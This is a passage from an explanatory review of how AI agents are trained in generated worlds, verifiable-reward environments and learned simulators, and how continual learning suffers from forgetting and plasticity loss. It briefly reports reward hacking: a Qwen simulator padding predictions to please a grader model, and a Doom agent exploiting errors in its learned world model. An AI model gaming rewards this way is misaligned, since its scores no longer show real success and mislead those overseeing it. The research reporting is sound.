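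DeepMind has tested SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, in generated worlds. In a demonstration of Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) generated a scene with a red door and a blue door and told SIMA to open each one. The company also gave SIMA goals in Genie 3's worlds. Genie 3 was not given the goals and only simulated the results of SIMA's actions, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. These tests show that an agent can act in a generated world, but not that it learns more there than in an ordinary game.

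According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*, agents in Genie 3 could take only certain actions, sessions lasted a few minutes, and scenes with several agents were unreliable. These limits would rule out some of what XLand offers, such as cooperation between two players and half an hour of practice on one task.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the next version in October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. This version became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google acknowledges that objects and details can still change over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), which gives the example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the visitor returns.

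This flaw also affects what agents can learn. An agent can discover by experiment that a hidden rule makes two objects vanish when they touch, but there is no rule to find if objects sometimes vanish because the generator failed to preserve them. An agent may also learn to exploit the generator's mistakes, as happened in David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work on learned simulators. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that making convincing fake worlds doesn't mean that AI understands the real one. Training may not require such understanding, but it does require actions to have consistent consequences.

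### How far the skills carry over

A large number of tasks can still have little variety. Procgen can produce endless levels of a game without changing its rules, and a model learned about as much from 8,000 similar cart-poles as from 16 that varied more. A better measure than the number of tasks is how much a new task can differ from the training tasks before the agent fails.

Most of the successful transfers were to closely related tasks. The robot hand's training transferred from a simulated hand to a real one, and the Adaptive Agent's tests all took place in XLand. Wang and colleagues went somewhat further by moving their model from bare mazes to furnished indoor scenes, though both settings involved indoor navigation. After further training on 5,000 recordings of such scenes, the model first trained on 32,000 mazes scored 21.9 decibels with 1,000 steps of context, compared with 19.7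 for one without maze training. With 40,000 recordings, the advantage shrank to about half a decibel, so maze training helped most when data about the new setting was scarce.

Google DeepMind's newer agent, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), appears to have broader skills. It uses the company's Gemini models to play and reason in 3D virtual worlds. Julian Togelius of New York University called this an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was open to the idea that it could help robotics, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

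It is hard to know how much of SIMA 2's ability comes from practice in varied worlds, because it builds on Gemini, which already had extensive knowledge of doors, tools and instructions. The Adaptive Agent, by contrast, learned everything through reinforcement learning in XLand. To measure the effect of practice on SIMA 2, researchers would have to train copies of the same Gemini model for different amounts of time in the games, then compare them in a game that none of them had played.

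## Reinforcement learning environments in current language models

Language models now also train in environments, most of them text-based, such as maths problems, code repositories and online shops. After pretraining, a model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

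### From a score to an update

The checking program compares an answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. A_i is called the attempt's advantage. Leaving out some safeguards against large steps, the parameters θ then change as follows:

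θ_new = θ + α × average of [A_i × ∇log π(attempt i)]

The gradient ∇log π(attempt i) is the direction that makes attempt i more likely, and α sets the step size. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If three attempts succeed instead, each success gets only 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

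If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. A task that the model solves half the time gives a mixed result in seven groups out of eight, while one that it solves once in a hundred attempts gives a mixed result in about 4 per cent of groups. Training therefore needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, as it did in XLand. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses problem generators that adjust their difficulty to the model. Once the model gets 90 per cent of the hardest problems right, the generator adds a harder level, such as longer lists to sort. With a fixed range of easy problems, the share that taught the model anything eventually fell to zero.

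### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to expand this kind of training. Suppose an agent is learning to shop on a website. Trajectory scaling gives it more attempts at the same purchases. Task scaling gives it other things to buy, or tighter budgets, on the same site. Environment scaling gives it sites that work differently, with different buttons, search tools or error messages.

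In a position paper without experiments, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need environment scaling to learn to adapt to new rules. They accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work with the same interface. Two environments count as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, so rewriting a site's hidden code does not create a new environment. In the card club's terms, environment scaling adds task diversity but not necessarily volatility.

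### How much carries over to unseen environments

More training on familiar tasks brings little improvement. Zeng and colleagues started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours of processor time on the same set raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead for about 1,100 hours on problems from 400 new generators raised the score by 3.37 points.

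Training on many tasks that share one set of rules brings large gains, but mostly on tasks with those rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each language model in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. In the shopping environment, training only on easy tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. The table shows the same model's scores after training on all the tasks in one environment.

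| Training environment | Gain there, in points | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Scores rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. After training in BabyAI, the model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

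*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study of transfer between domains, also found that training often lowered performance in unseen environments. But *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that training in a code sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run programs, improved performance in every domain tested, including physics and long documents. A sandbox is useful for many kinds of work, which may be why training in one transferred better than training in BabyAI.

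To measure the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 or 256 problem generators and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with each larger set. One generator can produce endless problems, so the benefit came from variety rather than the amount of data. However, every generator in this experiment gives the model a question and checks a single answer, so this is arguably task scaling by Zhang's definition.

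Xi and colleagues came closer to testing environment scaling by training the 7-billion-parameter model in two environments in turn. Training in WebShop alone had raised its TextCraft score by 7 points, and adding a second environment increased that gain to between 10 and 16 points. But a model trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone. With so few environments, the choice of environment mattered at least as much as the number.

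### Language models that simulate environments

Real environments take work to build, and some actions, such as deleting a company's files, are too harmful to practise in them. A language world model is a language model trained to simulate the environment. Given what an agent has done so far and its next command, it predicts the text the environment would return, such as an error message.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two such models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They cover seven domains, including computer terminals, web search, software engineering and Android phones, whose screens they represent as text. Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. The models first continued pretraining on recordings and professional texts, then learned from about 7,000 examples to reason before predicting. In the last stage, reinforcement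 learning rewarded accurate predictions. Another language model supplied most of the reward score, and the model in training learned to raise this score by adding phrases about how well an operation had gone. Programs that checked some predictions exactly helped to correct this.

On a test that compared predictions with real responses, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the same Qwen model without this training. Search results were the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.8, so these simulators still make many mistakes.

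Simulated environments can still be useful for training. The team simulated 4,000 environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital work that the simulator had not been trained on. Training in them raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8 after training.

In another experiment, on tasks involving many software tools, simulated practice lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received a description of each environment's hidden state and instructions to inject errors. The team based these descriptions on successful runs in real environments, so the simulator did not fully replace those environments.

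An agent that practised searching for information in simulations of invented worlds, such as one with a future smartphone market, improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test that used the real web. An agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator was designed to keep full answers out of its search results, which forced the agent to open pages, so harder practice may explain the difference better than simulation does.

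The Qwen team also used one network as both simulator and agent. After reinforcement learning on predicting an environment's responses, and with no further training, the 35-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3 to 39.6 on a benchmark of terminal tasks and from 53.6 to 64.9 on one of the OpenClaw benchmarks. When it predicted the result of a command in its reasoning, it was right 78 per cent of the time, up from 70. This is evidence that learning to predict an environment helps a model act in it. But some of the gain may come from any practice at careful reasoning, so a stronger test would have given the comparison model the same amount of reinforcement learning on a different task.

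### New abilities or sharper ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

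Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training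 on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did enable a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample, using puzzles in an invented programming language. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO failed, as expected from the formula when every attempt gets the same reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, eventually reaching 100 per cent on new puzzles of the same type. In a separate set of tasks, trained models still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

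A base model that fails 128 times may still have a tiny chance of success, since a solution it finds once in 100,000 attempts would probably not appear in 128. But an ability that succeeds so rarely would have no practical use, so describing the result of training as "sharpening" an existing ability is not very informative.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question what a falling pass@k means. They point out that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails on other problems. In their experiment, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed on a larger number that the base model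 had solved. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems the model had not yet solved and penalised its wrong answers. This raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on a 30-problem competition, a gain of three problems. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. The method clearly prevents most of the loss, but the evidence that it adds new abilities is weaker.

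Other work from 2026 is divided on this question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, though longer training modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems to raise both pass@1 and pass@256 in three families of models. This fits Yue's finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend a weaker one's abilities.

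The two sides now disagree less than their titles suggest. Ordinary RLVR mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, but new abilities can appear when training gives partial credit, concentrates on unsolved problems or uses outside help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, adds that the result depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Most of the experiments tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on single problems, so they provide little evidence about the largest training runs or about long tasks in an environment.

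The distinction matters less on long tasks, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they did across the ten-token answers. If training raises an agent's reliability on each of 20 steps from 50 to 95 per cent, the agent finishes the task 36 per cent of the time instead of about once in a million attempts. Completing the task is then, for practical purposes, a new ability, even though the agent could already perform every step.

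### Consequences for the two camps

Scaling on static text alone no longer produces the leading models. Advocates of scaling can reconcile this with their view, as Amodei does, by treating reinforcement learning as another objective that scales. Critics can reply that much of the benefit depends on which environments people choose to build. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their generators by hand after finding that language models could not reliably produce good ones.

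The experiments give less support to the case for a separate world model. The Qwen simulators are language models that predict text one token at a time, and the network that both simulated and acted had no separate part for prediction. These results suggest that a model can learn to predict its environment through training alone. They don't show that a designed module would be worse, because none of the experiments included one for comparison. The experiments also provide little evidence about volatility. The Qwen team's injected errors come closest to testing it, but a tool that sometimes fails is more like noise than a change of rules.

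Outsiders can check little of this for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish their leading models' parameter counts, full architectures or training data. They also don't list the environments they use or say how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One of these systems could contain a separate world-model component, although there is no public sign of one. The Qwen team publishes far more, but it started several of its comparisons from internal versions of its models and trained partly on in-house recordings, so other researchers can't repeat those experiments exactly.

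## Learning while the data itself keeps shifting

In most of the training described so far, a developer collects many documents or environments and trains the model on them in random order, so the examples early in training look much like those later on. Under drift, as at the card club, examples arrive in the order they occur. Standard networks trained this way forget old skills and, over a long enough time, also lose the ability to learn new ones.

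### How a second task erases the first

Suppose a model predicts the price of a café order. It has two parameters, w₁ for a coffee and w₂ for a cake. In task A, every order is one coffee and one cake and costs 10. In task B, every order is a single coffee and costs 2. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes each parameter as follows:

w_i ← w_i − α × (prediction − price) × x_i

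Here x_i is the number of that item in the order, and α is the step size. Both parameters start at 0. Training on task A changes them by equal amounts, so they end at 5 each, which gives the right total. Task B involves no cakes, so w₂ stays at 5 while w₁ falls to 2. The model now prices a coffee correctly but predicts 7 for the original order instead of 10. Parameters of 2 and 8 would have suited both tasks, but task B's loss doesn't depend on the price of a cake, so training on it doesn't keep the old total correct.

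Alternating between the tasks fixes this. Another round of task A raises both parameters by 1.5, and another of task B brings w₁ back down to 2. The error on the original order has halved, from 3 to 1.5, and further rounds move the parameters towards 2 and 8.

Many tasks share the same parameters in a large network, so learning from new data can damage what the network already knew, sometimes so severely that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that updating a whole model on a single example causes this kind of harm. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can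 cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Losing the ability to learn

Retraining on old data prevents forgetting, but a network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested for it with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They turned it into a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

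The networks got up to 88 per cent of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 categories of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The original network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 categories, and its accuracy was 5 per cent lower by the end.

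The worst failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot shaped like an ant had to walk forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The data can shift even in a fixed environment, because an agent sees different things as its own behaviour changes.

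In networks that had lost plasticity, Dohare and colleagues found that some units output zero for every input. Their gradients were therefore also zero, so they stopped learning. The parameters had also grown, which tends to slow learning, and many units had come to duplicate one another. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units output only zero after 800 tasks. Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Changing the task less often did not prevent the loss, and Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, made it much worse.

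These results count against the idea that a changing environment is enough to produce a good learner. In the meta-learning experiments, networks learned to adapt because the outer loop kept sampling the same kinds of change. Here the outer loop itself had to keep adjusting to the changes, and long exposure to them made standard networks worse at adapting. A network trained this way needs an extra mechanism to preserve its ability to learn.

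### Continual backpropagation

The mechanism can be quite simple. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate a network's gradients. The continual backpropagation of Dohare and colleagues adds a small amount of replacement, in which little-used units get a fresh start. After each ordinary gradient update, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score u for each unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|. Here h is the unit's output, and the sum covers the strengths of its outgoing connections.
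2. It exempts units below a minimum age, since a new unit needs time to become useful.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a running total. When the total passes 1, it selects the unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives that unit random incoming connections, like those at the start of training, and sets its outgoing connections to zero. The unit's score and age also return to zero.

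The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it has no effect on predictions until training changes them. In the experiment with 100 categories, the replacement rate was one in 100,000 units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. Combined with a small penalty on large parameters, it kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps on a floor with constant friction. The penalty alone, a common technique called L2 regularisation, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. The results therefore support special mechanisms for learning, but not necessarily a new architecture, and certainly not a separate world model.

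The experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting. The ImageNet test evaluated the network only on its current pair of categories, and the other image experiment kept supplying the old categories. Continual backpropagation might make forgetting worse, because a unit that matters only for an old task may be inactive during a new one, and its score would then fall until the algorithm replaced it.

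Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He would combine continual backpropagation with a learned step size for each parameter, so that most parameters would barely change in response to a new example. Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, found that a similar idea works in a much simpler system, which estimates how often each item appears in a stream, such as the commands a computer user types. Giving each item its own learning rate, which could rise as well as fall, helped the system respond quickly to a change while keeping its other estimates stable. It is unclear whether this would work in a large network. Javed thinks developers could not add the new algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train one with them from the start.

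### Whether size solves the problem

Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) ran a similar test on transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages before starting again. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell and threw the copy away.

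Practice in other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but all the models eventually became slower at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The researchers fitted a scaling law to the point where the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those for vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies T by about 1.8, so delaying the loss further requires a disproportionately larger model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't prevent the loss.

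The same formula suggests that the loss begins late in large models. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, it would begin after about 60 trillion tokens, more than forty times as many as Chinchilla trained on. This is a rough guess, since the largest model in the experiment was less than a two-hundredth of that size. The measured effect was also so small that differences between languages obscured it. But a model that kept learning for years after its release could reach that point even if its original training stopped well short of it.

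Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a shuffled mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens, the one with 27 million parameters had become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was in its first test. When the languages came in turn, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The comparison is inexact because the first tests took place after different amounts of training. Still, drift can't be the only cause if a steady mixture has the same effect. It is also unclear what goes wrong inside the network. In one model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but another model kept getting worse without a similar increase in inactive units.

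### The case for learning throughout deployment

Sutton and Javed accept these difficulties because they consider it essential that an agent keep learning as its surroundings change. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and an approximation that suits its present surroundings will not suit every other place or time.

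Javed applies the same argument to simulators. Engineers who train self-driving cars in a simulator have to keep finding and correcting the ways it differs from the real world. He would rather the agent learn its own model of the world, which it could correct from experience.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that faster computers will close the gap between agent and world: more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which leaves it with more to model. The paper contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks converge on the same underlying model of reality as they grow. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, an agent trained on a rich enough set of simulations might need no further learning in the real world.

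Some formal versions of the big world hypothesis assign the agent a limited capacity. *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper, objects that such limits can be arbitrary and may restrict the benefits of scaling. It instead treats the agent as part of the environment, which constrains the agent however large it becomes and so makes the hypothesis harder to escape by scaling. This argument shows that an agent must keep adapting, but not that it must do so by changing its parameters.

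Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A fixed method of producing synthetic data would also fall behind as the agent improved. They think an agent's own experience avoids these limits. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

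Silver and Sutton want agents to live in one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months. Its reward would come from measured results, such as resting heart rate, because an expert who judges advice in advance may fail to recognise a better strategy. AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from experience can take a system beyond what human data teaches, but not that an agent can learn from data that keeps shifting, since the rules of formal proof don't change. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context as a form of learning from experience, alongside updates to a network's parameters.

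David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this Europe's largest seed round. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. Transformer reports that the company has no product yet and probably won't for some time.

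Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton instead wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed doesn't object to pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. According to the investor's account, Silver's agent learns in "a world built to teach it", but Sutton thinks any artificial world is tiny compared with the real one. Both companies want AI to learn from experience, but they disagree about where that experience should come from and whether human data should come first.

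### What could replace continual updates

A system may get many of the benefits of continual learning without continually updating its parameters. It can keep a long record in its context, write notes for later use or retrieve documents when it needs them. The Adaptive Agent, for example, kept improving with frozen parameters by using only its context. Developers can also retrain the model from time to time.

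Notes and retrieval suit facts, such as a user's preferences or the details of a new product. They also avoid forgetting, because adding a document leaves the old ones intact. But the model has to use what it reads well, and GPT-5.1 often failed to do so in CL-bench. Javed objects that some changes require more than notes. He describes people who lost the sense of where their limbs are and could no longer walk, then learned to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Written instructions would hardly have been enough. The example is persuasive for physical skills, but less so for office work, where instructions are often enough.

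Periodic retraining does change the parameters, and in the experiment with 100 categories, the network retrained from scratch did better by the end than the one that had simply kept learning. The main drawbacks are cost and delay. The coding tool Cursor already uses a cheaper version, which, as Javed understands it, collects data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch. This resembles shuffled training, so it reduces forgetting. But it can't easily teach the model something that only one user wants, and Javed points out that most uses provide a single stream of data rather than thousands.

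Test-time training is a compromise between relying on context and permanently updating the model. The system trains briefly on the task at hand, such as a few examples of a new puzzle, and in the simplest version then restores its original parameters. This prevents damage from building up across tasks, but the system loses what it learned unless it saves the changed copy. The Vietnamese tests by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues followed the same procedure on a much larger scale. The copies learned more slowly when the original model had trained for too long, which suggests a limit to the method, since restoring the original parameters can't bring back plasticity the original had already lost.

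All these methods, including continual updates, also depend on the agent noticing that something has changed. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents to cross a grid where touching lava ended the episode with a penalty, then made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut. Agents using some exploration methods found the shortcut, while agents using other methods never did. An agent that keeps to its old route earns the same reward as before, so nothing in its experience shows that a better route now exists.

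## Ha and Schmidhuber's world model and its successors

An agent with a learned world model can practise without acting in its real environment. It records some experience, trains a network to predict what follows each action, and then uses those predictions to try out new behaviour. Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since 1990, and his 2018 design with David Ha became a standard starting point for later researchers.

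### From the first controllers to "On Learning to Think"

*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) describes Schmidhuber's 1990 version, which had two recurrent networks. A controller C chose actions, and a model M learned to predict C's next inputs, including rewards. M's parameters were then fixed, and M replaced the environment. M received C's actions and fed its predictions back to C, and gradient descent adjusted C towards actions with high predicted rewards.

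This worked poorly in noisy environments, where M usually learned to predict only an average. If a ball goes left half the time and right half the time, the average puts it in the middle, where it never goes. C also had to simulate every future one step at a time, whereas a person planning a journey thinks about trains and hotels, not each footstep.

The 2015 proposal lets C learn how to use M. Through trainable connections, C can send M a pattern of activity and read the response. It can use M to simulate the future, use only a useful part of M, or ignore M by setting the connections to zero. M's parameters stay fixed while C learns, and M trains between trials on the agent's whole recorded history. C is also rewarded for experiments that help M compress this history. For example, a video of falling apples takes far less space to store once M has learned how gravity works.

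Schmidhuber argues for this design by measuring information as program length, the same way Legg and Hutter's formula measures complexity. Suppose M has learned to predict videos of people putting toys into boxes, and C must make a robot do the same. M already represents how hands move, so C may need only a short program to find and reuse this knowledge, and a search finds short programs sooner than long ones. The argument holds only if M contains a lot of relevant information and C can extract it quickly. The paper reports no experiments that test this.

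### The three parts of the 2018 system

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a simpler system and tested it on two video games. The first was a top-down car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. They trained the first two of the system's three parts on recordings of 10,000 runs in which an agent acted at random.

The vision part, V, is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Each frame has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total, and V reduces these to a latent representation, z, of 32 numbers.

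The memory part, M, is an LSTM that predicts the next z:

P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)

Here a_t is the action, z_t is the current compressed frame and h_t is the LSTM's memory of what came before. For each number in z, M outputs a mixture of five Gaussians, or bell curves, each with its own probability. This avoids averaging the possible outcomes, because one curve can represent the ball going left and another the ball going right.

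The controller C chooses the action with a single linear formula:

a_t = W_c [z_t h_t] + b_c

C receives the 32 numbers in z and the 256 in h, and sets the steering, accelerator and brake. It therefore has 288 × 3 weights plus 3 constants, or 867 parameters, compared with 4,348,547 in V and 422,368 in M. Ha and Schmidhuber kept C small so that they could tune it by evolutionary search. In each generation, each of 64 versions of C drove 16 tracks, and the search moved towards the settings that scored best. Ha and Schmidhuber trained V and M without the rewards.

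The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. The best earlier result was 838.

| Input to the controller | Controller parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| z from V | 99 | 632 |
| z from V, with an extra layer in C | 1,443 | 788 |
| z from V and h from M | 867 | 906 |

The improvement from adding the predictive model, M, can't be due to a larger controller, since the controller with a hidden layer and no access to M had more parameters and did worse. But M's hidden state, h, summarises earlier frames as well as helping to predict the next one, so some of the improvement may come from memory alone.

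C drove in the real game and used M only as a source of information, so this experiment also didn't involve planning or practice in a simulator. Evolution took 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million races, to produce a controller that averaged 900 over 1,024 tracks. The result is therefore not evidence that world models reduce the data needed for training.

### Training inside the dream

The second experiment did replace the game with the model. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

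Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 runs with random actions. This time M also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, which made it a complete simulator. Given an action, M produced a new z and either continued the episode or ended it. C trained entirely in this simulation, which they call a dream, and then played the real game.

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how much randomness there is in sampling the dream from M's predictions. The usual method raises each probability in the mixture to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1. If M gives a fireball a 20 per cent chance of appearing, that chance is unchanged at τ = 1, rises to about 26 per cent at τ = 1.30 and falls to about one in a million at τ = 0.10. A higher temperature also widens each bell curve, so fireballs move less predictably.

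| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any behaviour earned a near-perfect score, so the agent did not learn to dodge and scored slightly worse than random play in the real game.

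In early experiments the agent also found ways to exploit errors in M. In some runs it moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing, and it also found movements that made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. M had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reached, and evolution favoured any controller that steered the dream into them. C could also read M's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game's engine.

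Randomness helped because the agent couldn't rely on exploiting a faulty prediction that the dream made only some of the time. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and skills that worked in the dream carried over to the game. At 1.30, the agent often died by bad luck, so the dream rewarded good play less. Its average score in the game fell, though its results became much more consistent.

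This randomness is noise in a learned simulator rather than volatility, because the temperature stayed the same throughout training and the simulator's rules never changed during play.

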